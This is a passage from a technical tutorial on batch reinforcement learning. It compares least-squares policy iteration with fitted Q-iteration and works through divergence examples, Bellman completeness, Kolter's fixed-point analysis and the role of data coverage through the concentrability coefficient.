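The policy under evaluation enters these equations only through $\phi'_i$, the features of the next state together with the action that the policy would take there. It does not enter b at all. Nor does it matter which policy chose the recorded action $a_i$, since the Q-function asks what happens after that action, whoever took it. The algorithm can therefore evaluate every policy from the same records:

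1. Start with any weights w, for instance all zero.
2. For each record, find the action with the highest estimated Q-value in the next state.
3. Use those actions to build A, then solve A w = b for new weights.
4. If the weights have hardly changed, stop. Otherwise go back to line 2.
5. Return the greedy policy for the final weights.

The algorithm never stores a policy separately, because the weights determine the greedy action in any state.

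The four transitions from the hand-worked example of fitted Q-iteration show how this works (going leads from A to B and then earns 10, while staying in A earns 0.5). With one feature for each pair of state and action, and a first policy that always stays, the algorithm computes these values:

| Policy evaluated | A, go | A, stay | B, go | B, stay | Next greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay in A, go from B |
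| Stay in A, go from B | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 | Go from both |
| Go from both | 9 | 8.6 | 10 | 9 | Go from both |

The record of staying in A gives the equation Q(A, stay) − 0.9 × Q(A, π(A)) = 0.5. While the policy stays in A, both terms contain the same unknown, so Q(A, stay) = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Once the policy goes from A instead, the same record gives Q(A, stay) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6.

### Minimising the Bellman error instead

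A more obvious way to evaluate a policy is to choose the weights that minimize the squared Bellman error. Computing that error requires the average target for each state and action, but each record has only one next state and so gives only one target. Jiang and Xie show that using a single target adds the target's variance to the squared error, and this variance depends on the Q-function being fitted.

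Suppose the courier wants to evaluate the policy of driving sound vans and servicing worn ones, and has a very long set of records, half of each action, with no extra cost for servicing. The true values are 50 for driving a sound van and 40 for servicing a worn one. Driving gives a target of 52 three times in four and 44 otherwise, so the squared difference from 50 averages 12 even though the Bellman error is zero. Servicing always gives a target of 40, so its squared difference is zero and the average over all the records is 6. Values of 47.1 and 38.6 lower this average to 5.1, because they are closer together than the true values and so make the targets vary less. Minimising the squared differences therefore gives the wrong values, and more records would not correct them.

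Baird's 1995 remedy is to draw two independent next states for each state and action. Each next state gives a difference between the Q-value and a target. Multiplying the two differences, instead of squaring one, gives the squared Bellman error on average because their random parts are independent. A simulator can supply the second next state by running the same step again, but the fleet cannot repeat a quarter. It could pair records of different vans in sound condition, since its model has only two states, but when states are continuous, almost no two records share a state.

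LSTDQ needs only one next state per record because A never contains $\phi'_i$ multiplied by itself, so chance differences in the next state average out over the records. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of instrumental variables, a statistical method for regressions whose inputs contain random error. Jiang and Xie also describe a fix, published by Antos and colleagues in 2008, that estimates the extra variance with a second regression and subtracts it. With linear functions, it gives the same result as LSTDQ.

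### Three chains

Lagoudakis and Parr first tested their algorithm on a problem where an earlier method had failed. Four states lie in a row, and the actions are left (L) and right (R). An action moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. A move off either end leaves the state unchanged. The reward is 1 in the two middle states and 0 in the end states, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy is RRLL, which means right in the first two states and left in the last two. Its expected discounted return is 9.1 from a middle state and 8.1 from an end state.

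*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) combined policy iteration with an LSTD-style estimate of state values, using a quadratic function of the state's number. Starting from RRRR, the method alternated forever between RRRR and LLLL. RRRR is worth less than 3 from every state. Lagoudakis and Parr explain that such an estimate weights each state by how often the evaluated policy visits it. RRRR spends 89 per cent of its time in the fourth state and 0.1 per cent in the first, so the estimate can be badly wrong on the left while barely worsening the overall fit.

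Least-squares policy iteration used the same quadratic features, with separate weights for each action. In the run that Lagoudakis and Parr show, it learned from 50 transitions with random actions, which visited the four states 24, 14, 28 and 34 per cent of the time. The first iteration evaluated the policy RRRR and produced RLLL, and the second produced RRLL. The weights converged two iterations later.

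The estimated values still had fairly large errors. Moving left and then following the optimal policy is worth 7.38, 8.38, 9.1 and 8.1 from the four states, and no quadratic fits these values exactly. The closest one is off by 0.18. But the better action is worth 0.72 more than the other in every state, so the estimates can be somewhat wrong and still rank the actions correctly.

A longer chain of 20 states, with rewards only at the two ends, was harder. The algorithm used 5,000 random steps and a fourth-degree polynomial for each action. It began with the policy of always going left and found the optimal policy after eight iterations. In the second iteration, however, the estimated values were poor and the new policy was no better than the one before.

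In a 50-state chain with rewards at states 10 and 41, the same kind of polynomial failed. After six iterations, the algorithm settled on a policy that resembled the optimal one but was worse, and using more records did not help. A fourth-degree polynomial is too smooth to represent two separate peaks and the dips around them. Lagoudakis and Parr replaced it with ten bell-shaped functions, called radial basis functions, spread along the chain, plus a constant, for each action. With the same number of records (10,000), the algorithm found the optimal policy in seven iterations.

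Lagoudakis and Parr also ran a version that minimised the Bellman error on this chain, using a simulator to draw the second next state. Its estimated values looked close to the true ones, but its policies were worse than those from LSTDQ and never settled. They speculate that the fixed point better preserves the relative sizes of the values, which determine the greedy policy.

In *Approximate Policy Iteration with Linear Action Models*, Yao and Szepesvári (2012) repeated the 50-state test with the radial features and 100 samples of each state and action. Least-squares policy iteration again found the optimal policy, but only at its fourteenth and last iteration. Their method, which first fits a linear model of what each action does, found it by the second.

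### A pendulum and a bicycle

The next test was a simulated pendulum on a cart, similar to the pole that Riedmiller's network later balanced. Ten times a second, the policy pushes the cart left or right with a force of 50 newtons or applies no force, and the simulator adds random noise of up to 10 newtons. The reward is −1 when the pendulum falls below the horizontal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. Lagoudakis and Parr used 30 features, ten for each action. They collected episodes of random actions, each lasting about six steps. They then tested each learned policy 1,000 times, for up to 3,000 steps (five minutes) each time. They repeated the whole experiment 100 times with newly collected episodes.

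With 1,000 training episodes, the policies balanced the pendulum for about 2,850 steps on average, and even the worst one balanced it at least half the time. A few runs found excellent policies from only 50 episodes. When Q-learning used each transition once, it never balanced the pendulum for more than a few dozen steps. When it went through the same records 100 times, it did better than least-squares policy iteration, averaging close to 3,000 steps after about 400 episodes. Lagoudakis and Parr attribute this to the radial features, whose similar sizes suit Q-learning's small adjustments. Yao and Szepesvári's model-based method also needed fewer episodes than least-squares policy iteration in their pendulum test.

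The bicycle test was harder, and the methods ranked differently. As in the later test of fitted Q-iteration, the goal was a kilometre away, and the bicycle started at a right angle to it. The policy could turn the handlebar or shift the rider's weight, and it used 100 features. The records came from random episodes of at most 20 steps. With 5,000 episodes, about 95 per cent of test rides reached the goal, and the algorithm typically converged in six to eight iterations. Q-learning's policies never reached the goal, even after 100 passes through the records, although they sometimes kept the bicycle upright for a whole test ride.

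Lagoudakis and Parr plotted one ride for each iteration of a single run. The first policy balanced the bicycle but did not ride it to the goal. The second headed for the goal and crashed. The later policies could reach the goal, though the sixth crashed on the ride shown, possibly because of noise.

The success also depended on several choices outside the algorithm. Lagoudakis and Parr cut the episodes at 20 steps because most later records came from bicycles that could no longer avoid falling. They added a reward for getting closer to the goal and another for becoming more upright. They chose a discount factor of 0.8 because it seemed to give more robust results. The simulator takes 100 steps a second, so this discount shrinks a reward one second away to about two ten-billionths of its value. The policy must therefore have learned to steer toward the goal almost entirely from the reward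 for getting closer.

### What the 2003 bound guarantees

Exact policy iteration improves the policy at every iteration because its Q-values are exact. Suppose instead that each estimate may be wrong by up to ε. If the algorithm overestimates one action by ε and underestimates the current policy's action by ε, it may switch to an action that is 2ε worse. The new policy can repeat this loss at every time step, so it can be worse than the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The next evaluation may correct the mistake or make another. The algorithm can then cycle between policies, as it did with RRRR and LLLL. Bertsekas writes in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* that researchers showed little concern about such cycles between poor policies, even though they had been documented in several simple examples.

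Lagoudakis and Parr adapted a general theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis to limit the damage. If ε bounds the error of the estimated Q-function in every iteration and at every state and action, then the policies $\pi_m$ eventually satisfy

$$\limsup_{m\to\infty}\; \left\lVert Q^{\pi_m} - Q^\star \right\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the left-hand side is the largest loss from any state and action. (They print the estimated Q-function in place of $Q^{\pi_m}$, but describe the result as a bound on the policies' performance. The two differ by at most ε.)

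With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1, the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 = 18. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound is uninformative even though the values are accurate to one per cent of their range. The error would have to be below 0.0056 to guarantee a loss of no more than 1.

The four-state chain has the same discount factor and rewards. Its quadratic features can't represent the optimal policy's values without an error of at least 0.18, so the bound is at least 32. The algorithm still found the optimal policy, so the actual loss was zero. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, which did not occur in the chain. A user who has only the records can't compute ε, because that requires the true Q-function of every policy the algorithm evaluated, including values for actions missing from the records.

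The theorem establishes that the possible loss shrinks to zero as the estimates become exact. Fitted Q-iteration has similar guarantees, according to Jiang and Xie.

### The two algorithms compared

| | Fitted Q-iteration | Least-squares policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| What is fitted | An approximation to the optimal Q-function, by regression on targets that use the best next action | The Q-function of the current policy, by solving a linear system |
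| Computing cost | One regression on all records per round, often for tens or hundreds of rounds | About k² operations per record and k³ per solution with k features, often for fewer than ten iterations |
| Convergence | Certain with fixed averaging weights, uncertain with most other methods, and linear regression can diverge | Each evaluation is a single solution, but the sequence of policies can cycle |
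| Choice of approximator | Any regression method | Any features, as long as the Q-function is linear in the weights |

The difference in the last row often determines which method to choose. Regression trees group the data themselves, while least-squares policy iteration depends on features that the user chooses beforehand. Amortila and colleagues prove that if those features can express a policy's Q-function exactly and A has an inverse, LSTDQ's estimate of the policy's value approaches the true value, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n records. Repeated regression needs a stronger condition on the features for such a guarantee. But least-squares policy iteration evaluates a series of policies, and features that suit one may not suit the next.

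Lagoudakis and Parr acknowledge that their algorithm cannot recover from a bad choice of features without the user's help. The user may not notice that help is needed. On the 50-state chain, the algorithm converged in six iterations with polynomial features and in seven with radial basis functions, so convergence did not show which policy was optimal.

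## When the approximator cannot hold the values: divergence and wrong solutions

Least-squares policy iteration stopped failing on the 50-state chain once Lagoudakis and Parr changed the features. But both algorithms can fail even when the features can express the right values, as a problem with two states and one weight shows.

### Two states and one weight

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) describes a system in which state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. There is only one action, so the Q-function has one value for each state. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight w and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so it is exactly right when w = 0.

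Suppose the data contain each transition once. Both transitions lead to state 2, so both targets are 2γw. Fitted Q-iteration chooses the new weight w′ that minimises (w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so

$$w' = \frac{6\gamma}{5}\,w.$$

If γ exceeds 5/6, the weight grows every round. With γ at 0.9 and a starting weight of 1, it passes 2 after ten rounds and 2,000 after a hundred, even though every reward is zero. The record of state 1 causes the growth. Its target is 1.8w while its prediction is w, so the regression raises the weight. This also raises the estimated value of state 2, which is used to compute the next round's targets. The record of state 2 lowers the weight, but not enough to offset the increase.

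The least-squares method seems to avoid the problem. In its equation Aw = b, A = 1 × (1 − 2γ) + 2 × (2 − 2γ) = 5 − 6γ, and b = 0 because the rewards are zero. The method returns the correct w = 0 at every discount factor except 5/6, where any weight solves the equation.

Now suppose state 1 gives a small reward e, so the true values are e for state 1 and 0 for state 2. The approximator can no longer match them exactly, but the closest fit, w = 0.2e, is off by at most 0.8e. The least-squares equation becomes (5 − 6γ)w = e, and fitted Q-iteration multiplies the weight by 6γ/5 and adds 0.2e each round.

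| Discount factor | Multiplier per round | Weight after 10 rounds of fitted Q-iteration | Weight from least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50e | 0.5e |
| 0.83 | 0.996 | 1.96e | 50e |
| 0.84 | 1.008 | 2.07e | −25e |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.90e | −2.5e |

When the discount factor rises from 0.83 to 0.84, the least-squares estimate for state 1 drops from 50e to −25e, while the true value stays at e. Fitted Q-iteration converges to the same 50e at 0.83 and diverges at 0.84, but after ten rounds the two runs have almost the same values. Someone who stops after ten rounds, as in the ECMO study, could not tell from the values which run would diverge.

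### Realizability and Bellman completeness

A class of functions is realizable if it contains the Q-function the algorithm is meant to find. In fitted Q-iteration, this is the optimal Q-function. In the evaluation step of least-squares policy iteration, it is the Q-function of the current policy. A class is Bellman complete if applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class, and so to any function the algorithm might reach, gives a function that is also in the class.

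With zero rewards, the two-state class is realizable but not complete. An exact update of the values w and 2w gives 2γw for both states, but the class can only express equal values when the weight is zero. The regression therefore fits the nearest function in the class, which makes the weight grow. If the class were complete, the regression would return the exact update given enough data, and fitted Q-iteration would behave like value iteration.

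Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness but never realizability. Suppose a process moves from stage 1 to stage 2 to stage 3 and then stays there, earning 1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, every stage is worth 10. A class that gives all stages the same value c is realizable, and it is complete because the update of c is 1 + 0.9c everywhere. If we add a feature that lets stage 2 have its own value, the class still contains the right answer but is no longer complete. When stage 2's value differs from the value shared by stages 1 and 3, the update gives stages 1 and 3 different values, because stage 1 leads to stage 2 and stage 3 leads to itself. The class can't represent that difference. A third feature, giving stage 1 its own value, restores completeness.

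Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that a class that gives one value per action to each group of states is complete exactly when, for every action, all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. This condition is called bisimulation. Stages 1 and 3 violate it because they lead to different groups. A regression tree also groups states, and a user who has only records can rarely confirm that every group meets this condition.

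Losing completeness does not always cause a failure. In the three-stage process, fitted Q-iteration still converges to 10, whatever the mix of records, because averaging within groups cannot enlarge the difference between two sets of values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that, with fixed groups, a form of value iteration that samples states from each group always converges. Its largest error is at most the largest spread of optimal values within a group, divided by 1 − γ. If the optimal values within each group differ by no more than 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the error is at most 5.

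### What completeness guarantees

Chen and Jiang prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration that depends on completeness. They assume independent records, a finite class F of candidate functions that is complete, and data that cover whatever any policy might visit. A number C, the concentrability coefficient, bounds how much more often a policy can visit a state and action than the data do. After enough rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return, provided that the number of records n is of the order of

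$$\frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many records. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many. The size of the class matters much less because the number of records required depends only on its logarithm. The guarantee holds even if the Q-functions keep oscillating. If the class is only nearly complete, the permitted loss grows gradually with how far it falls short of completeness.

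They also analyse the method of Antos and colleagues, which corrects the Bellman error with a second regression, and show that it separates the two requirements. The class it searches must contain the optimal Q-function, and the class for the second regression, G, must contain the Bellman update of every function in the first. Adding functions to G cannot violate this condition, though it increases the amount of data needed. The user still has to choose a G rich enough to contain these updates, which nobody can compute from the records.

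Chen and Jiang could not prove that some such extra condition is necessary, but they conjectured that realizability and good coverage alone are not enough for any algorithm whose only information about states is the values its candidate functions assign to them. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) reports that Foster and colleagues showed in 2021 that those two conditions are not enough to learn or evaluate a policy from a reasonable number of records. The worst case therefore requires some further condition, though not necessarily completeness.

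One alternative is to start from candidate models of the whole system. Chen and Jiang prove that realizability, which here means that one of the candidates is the true model, is enough if the data have good coverage. Each model has its own optimal Q-function and Bellman updates, so the user can build both required classes from the models. The proof covers only how many records are needed, and searching the models could take far too long in practice.

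### When repeated regression converges

Wu and colleagues show that fitted Q-iteration can fail to converge even when temporal-difference learning converges, although it resembles temporal-difference learning with more steps per target. Fitted Q-iteration completes a regression in each round, but many other algorithms do not. Temporal-difference learning takes one small step towards the current targets and then recomputes them, while a deep Q-network takes many steps before updating its targets.

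A change to the two-state example shows why. Suppose the value of state 2 is −2w instead of 2w, rewards are zero, γ is 0.9, and the data contain twenty records of state 1 and one of state 2. Each full regression now multiplies the weight by −1.35, so the weight changes sign and grows in size. With one feature, a step of temporal-difference learning moves the weight only part of the way to the regression's answer. Moving a tenth of the way from w to −1.35w gives 0.765w, so repeated steps shrink the weight to the correct value of zero. Smaller steps do not help in the original example, because moving a tenth of the way from w to 1.08w gives 1.008w, and the weight still grows. Wu and colleagues also give examples where fitted Q-iteration converges and temporal-difference learning does not.

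They derive exact conditions for both methods when the policy is fixed, the Q-function is linear in its features, and the data include every state and action that the policy visits. With $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ as in the least-squares equations, each round of regression multiplies the error in the weights by the matrix

$$H = \gamma \left( \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\mathsf T} \right)^{-1} \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i'^{\mathsf T}.$$

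If no eigenvalue of H equals 1, fitted Q-iteration converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of H have absolute value less than 1. If the least-squares matrix A is invertible, temporal-difference learning converges for small enough step sizes exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. In the original two-state example, H is 6γ/5 and A is 5 − 6γ, so both conditions fail when γ is above 5/6.

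In algorithms between these two, such as a linear version of the deep Q-network, taking more steps towards each set of targets can make the divergence worse if some features are combinations of others. This can happen even though people usually hold targets fixed to stabilise learning. None of these results covers the version of fitted Q-iteration that takes a maximum over actions, because its policy changes as it learns.

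Wu and colleagues point out that requiring H to have no eigenvalue equal to 1 is a mild condition. When it holds and the features can express the policy's values exactly, every solution of the least-squares system gives the right Q-function. But the condition does not limit the error when the features are even slightly inadequate. In the two-state example it fails only at γ = 5/6, yet at γ = 0.83 and γ = 0.84 the reward e, which the features cannot express, produced estimates of 50e and −25e respectively.

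### How wrong the fixed point can be

*The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) showed that no general limit on the error exists, even with an almost perfect feature. The example has two states, and each leads to either state with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.99, and the rewards give true values of 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives values that are wrong by at most 0.001. Under the policy, each state occurs half the time, but the data may contain them in other proportions. Kolter's formula for the least-squares solution gives the following estimates.

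| Share of records from the first state | Estimate for the first state (true value 1) | Estimate for the second state (true value 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 1.049 |
| 70% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 70.9% | 2.55 | 2.68 |
| 71.2% | −5.27 | −5.54 |

Between the last two rows, the estimate can be arbitrarily large in either direction. These figures assume unlimited data, so they contain no sampling error.

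The Bellman errors explain how this happens. With 70.9 per cent of the records from the first state, the estimated value of that state is 0.024 below its target, and that of the second state is 0.056 above. Multiplied by the feature, these errors average zero over the records, as the least-squares equations require. But the policy visits the two states equally often, so the errors average 0.016 over its visits. Using Jiang and Xie's expression for the gap between predicted and true value, dividing this average by 1 − γ, which is 0.01, gives an overestimate of 1.6.

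If the records contain states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, the error cannot grow like this. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy later proved that the error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, measured as an average over those visits. Kolter extended the guarantee to some other mixtures of records. His condition is that if we take any function the features can express, average it over next states and fit the features to the result, the fitted function is no larger than the original. In his example, this holds as long as the first state supplies no more than about 51 per cent of the records. Under this condition, the error is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error, where κ is 1 if the data match the policy's visits and grows as they differ.

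A user can estimate Kolter's condition from the records. Kolter proposed reweighting the records to satisfy it, keeping the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. He left open how best to choose these weights when the states are continuous.

### Weighting the records by the policy's own visits

The same idea removes the divergence in the two-state example. Suppose the process starts in state 1. Counting later visits for less, it spends a share 1 − γ of its time in state 1 and γ in state 2. With γ at 0.9, the regression should therefore give the two records weights of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of equal weights. Each round then multiplies w by

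$$\frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1+3\gamma},$$

which is 0.924 at this discount factor and below 1 at every γ below 1. The small reward no longer causes wild estimates either. The least-squares weight is 0.38e at γ = 0.83 and 0.37e at 0.84. The values are still wrong, because the approximator can't match e and 0, but by less than e.

This works in general for a fixed policy. Every visit after the first is the next state of the visit before it, so the average squared difference between two Q-functions over the next states is at most 1/γ times the average over the visits. Discounting multiplies squared differences by γ², so the root-mean-square difference between the targets is at most √γ times the difference between the Q-functions. A regression with the same weights cannot enlarge that difference if the class is convex (contains every weighted average of its members). The Q-functions therefore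 move closer together every round, even without completeness.

Van der Laan and Kallus use this in fitted Q-evaluation, the version of fitted Q-iteration that evaluates a fixed policy. With exact weights and unlimited data, their method converges to an error at most 1/(1 − √γ) times the smallest error the function class allows, or about 19 times at γ = 0.9.

In practice, one has to estimate the weights from the records too. The bound contains the product of the error in the weights and the class's distance from completeness, so that term disappears if either is zero. The proofs assume independent records and a limit on how much more often any state and action occur under the policy than in the data. They also require a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

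Van der Laan and Kallus tested estimated weights on a version of the pole-balancing problem, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's estimated value from 6.00 to 5.15 and did better in 44 of the 50 datasets. The improvement is modest, possibly because the data already resembled the policy's own visits and the unweighted method was not diverging. In their small examples with exact weights, ordinary fitted Q-evaluation slowed down or diverged as the data moved away from the policy, while the weighted version stayed stable.

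Learning a policy is harder because the right weights depend on the policy the algorithm is trying to find. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, replace the maximum over actions with a smooth version controlled by a temperature. At a high temperature, the policy stays close to a fixed reference policy and changes little when the Q-function changes, so the iteration converges from any starting point. The algorithm then gradually lowers the temperature, re-estimating the weights at each stage. Exact convergence requires the function class to contain the optimal Q-function for the final temperature, along with coverage and regularity conditions. Recovering the ordinary maximum also requires a condition on the gap in value between the best action and the others.

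### Errors that users can and cannot see

Exploding values, like those on some grids in the hill-car test, are easy to notice. Smaller errors can also be visible when estimates fall outside the range of possible values. If rewards lie between 0 and e and γ is 0.83, every true value lies between 0 and e/(1 − 0.83), or about 5.9e, so estimates of 50e and −25e must be wrong.

Clipping the values to the possible range removes this warning. In the two-state example with γ at 0.9 and a reward of e, the possible range is 0 to 10e. When fitted Q-iteration uses clipping, the values stop changing after sixteen rounds, at 5.6e for state 1 and 10e for state 2. The true values are e and 0, but a user would see a run that converged to values within the possible range.

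Other wrong solutions look normal even without clipping. In Kolter's example, the largest reward is 0.035, so values up to 3.5 are possible. The estimate of 2.55 therefore passes the check, although the true value is 1. If the baseline were worth 1.5, a user who trusted the estimate would replace it with a policy worth a third less.

At γ = 0.5, the estimates in the two-state example converge quickly to 0.5e for state 1 and e for state 2. Both are within range, and a small change in the discount factor barely changes them. But they rank state 2 above state 1, so someone using them to choose a starting state would choose state 2 and earn nothing. Even the closest possible fit, with w = 0.2e, ranks the states in this wrong order. The weight of −25e is absurd, but it happens to rank them correctly.

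Least-squares policy iteration can fail without diverging, even when its features seem good enough. According to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), alternating approximate evaluation with greedy improvement can reliably converge to a policy that is arbitrarily far from optimal, even if the features can express the optimal policy as a greedy policy and represent its values with no error on the data it would generate.

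A user can check for such errors by comparing predictions with targets in separate groups of records. At γ = 0.5, state 1 shows a clear misfit, with a prediction of 0.5e and a target of 1.5e. When results are random, the user has to average many similar records or train a second, more flexible model to predict the differences, much as Chen and Jiang's second class does. If that model can predict the differences on held-out records, the Q-function has not solved the Bellman equation.

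This test becomes less sensitive as γ approaches 1. In Kolter's example, the differences to detect are only 0.024 and 0.056, although the values are wrong by about 1.6.

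## When the data do not cover what the new policy does

Suppose a treatment works only if doctors lower the dose on five days in a row, and every patient starts on the full dose. The doctors in the records lowered the dose on one day in ten, whatever they had done the day before, so each patient had a one in 100,000 chance of completing the sequence. Even if a hospital has records of 100,000 patients, covering 500,000 days, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them completed it.

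Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a new policy would visit, which is different from sample size. If the doctors had lowered the dose on half of all days, one patient in 32 would have completed the sequence, and 1,000 patients would supply about 31 examples. When the dose is lowered on one day in ten, a million patients supply about ten examples.

Both learning algorithms can join transitions from different episodes, as fitted Q-iteration did in the hill-car test, and this sometimes makes up for having few episodes that contain the whole sequence. If some patients arrived already on a low dose, their records would show the effects of the later reductions, and no single patient would have to go through all five days. But if every patient starts on the full dose, only the records of patients who have already had four reductions can show what a fifth does.

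### The concentrability coefficient

Chen and Jiang measure coverage with a simplified form of a coefficient that Munos introduced in 2003. Let μ(s,a) be the share of state s and action a in the distribution that produced the records. Let ν(s,a) be the probability that some policy is in state s and takes action a at a particular step. The concentrability coefficient is the smallest number C for which

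$$\nu(s,a) \le C\,\mu(s,a)$$

for every state, action, step and policy.

In the dosing example, the fifth reduction makes up one in 500,000 recorded days, but a policy that always lowers the dose is certain to reach it on day five, so C is 500,000. If the doctors had lowered the dose on half of all days, C would be 160. Adding more patients treated in the same way would not change either number. The courier's fleet never services a worn van, so μ is zero there and C is infinite.

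### How coverage enters the guarantees

Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration also has a more general form, which covers function classes that are not quite Bellman complete. If we leave out constant factors and one term that is never the largest, the loss after k rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left( V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{C\,\epsilon_F} \right) + \frac{\gamma^k\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

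Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, n is the number of records and |F| is the number of candidate functions. The class may not be able to express the Bellman update of every function in it, and $\epsilon_F$ is the mean squared error, over the data, of its best approximation to the update it fits worst. This error is zero if the class is complete.

The first term in the bracket comes from having a limited number of records. It depends on n/C, so poor coverage has the same effect as having fewer records. A million patients give 5 million recorded days, so with C = 500,000, n/C is 10, which is also the number of patients one would expect to have completed the sequence.

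The second term does not contain n, so collecting more data from the same doctors does not reduce it. It contains the factor C because a policy may visit a state and action up to C times as often as they appear in the data, so the mean squared error under the policy can be up to C times the error over the data. Suppose a Q-function is exact on every recorded day except the one in 500,000 that shows a fifth reduction, where it is off by 7. Its root mean squared error over the data is only 0.01, and a test on held-out records would look excellent. But under the new policy every patient reaches a fifth reduction, where the Q-function is off by 7.

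The factor 1/(1 − γ)² has two sources. Each round adds a new regression error to γ times the error left from the round before, so the accumulated error can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one round. Acting greedily on the result adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), for the same reason as in the 2003 bound for least-squares policy iteration. Together they multiply the regression error by about 100 when γ is 0.9 and by about 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The last term in the bound is the loss from stopping after k rounds.

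According to Chen and Jiang, Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of a closely related setting gave an error bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, even when the function class is adequate. Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many records, compared with four times as many for Chen and Jiang's bound. However, the 2008 analysis covers infinite function classes, while Chen and Jiang's covers only finite ones.

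For least-squares policy iteration, Chen and Jiang cite a 2012 analysis by Lazaric and colleagues and remark that such guarantees often need similar but more complicated assumptions. The 2003 bound, which also contains 1/(1 − γ)², shows why. Its ε is the largest error at any state and action, but records can only limit the average error over the data. Converting that average into an error over the states and actions a policy visits requires a coverage coefficient. The coefficient has to hold for every policy the algorithm goes through, and one poorly covered policy early on can spoil the later ones.

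*Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) shows that the loss grows with the horizon factor 1/(1 − γ), instead of its square, for two methods that estimate the Bellman error directly, including the one that corrects the estimate with a second regression. The second-regression method needs fewer records by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Fitted Q-iteration has the same advantage if it happens to converge, because it then reaches a solution of that method.

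Their guarantees also use a smaller coefficient, which compares the data with a policy's visits averaged over time instead of at each step separately. If we ignore discounting, a policy that always lowers the dose spends one day in five on the fifth reduction, so the coefficient falls from 500,000 to 100,000, which is still far too large for most hospitals.

### Why users can seldom compute the coefficient

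The coefficient was easy to calculate in the dosing example because we specified how patients move from one dose to the next. A real user would have to find the largest ratio over every possible policy, including policies that change from day to day. For this reason, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) call the assumption of a bounded coefficient hard to verify in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. The calculation also requires knowing where each policy would lead, and the records provide the least information about this where coverage is poor.

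A user can still look for gaps in the data. With a few states and actions, it is enough to count how often each action was taken in each state. With continuous states, almost every recorded state is unique, so the user has to estimate how densely the records fill each region. The user also needs to check how often the state itself occurs, because the behaviour policy may usually take the proposed action there even if the state is rare. If only ten patients reached four reductions and nine of them then had a fifth, the fifth reduction would look like standard practice, but the estimate of its value would be based on only nine patients.

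Sometimes no dataset can give good coverage. Chen and Jiang show this with a process that branches at every decision and whose branches never rejoin. With two actions and twenty decisions, it has 1,048,576 end points. Each pays 1 with probability one half, except one, where the probability is slightly higher. Each end point has a policy that always reaches it, but the data must be divided among all of them, so C is at least a million however the user collects the records. The function classes satisfy realizability and completeness, so the difficulty comes entirely from coverage.

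Many realistic problems are easier to cover, because different sequences of actions lead back to the same situations. Chen and Jiang consider an agent that sees camera images of a small grid. The number of possible images may be enormous, but if the images depend only on which of 50 squares the agent occupies, and there are four actions, some mixture of policies produces data with C no larger than 200. The user must still have collected the data with roughly that mixture.

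### Covering every policy or only a good one

The coefficient C takes in every policy, including ones that nobody would consider. Liu and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions, where the behaviour policy usually takes the better one. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, C is 100, because a policy that always takes the worse action takes it 100 times as often as the behaviour policy does. For a policy that always takes the better action, the ratio is about 1.01.

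Doctors tend to avoid decisions with a poor expected outcome, so medical records may contain few or no examples of such decisions for many conditions. This makes C very large or infinite, even when the records contain plenty of examples of good practice. A guarantee that requires coverage of every policy then gives no useful bound, although a good policy could be learned from the records.

But plain fitted Q-iteration needs data on the worse action to rule it out. Suppose the better action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent, and only two of 200 records are of the worse action. There is a 9 per cent chance that both of those succeeded, in which case the algorithm estimates the worse action's success rate at 100 per cent and recommends it.

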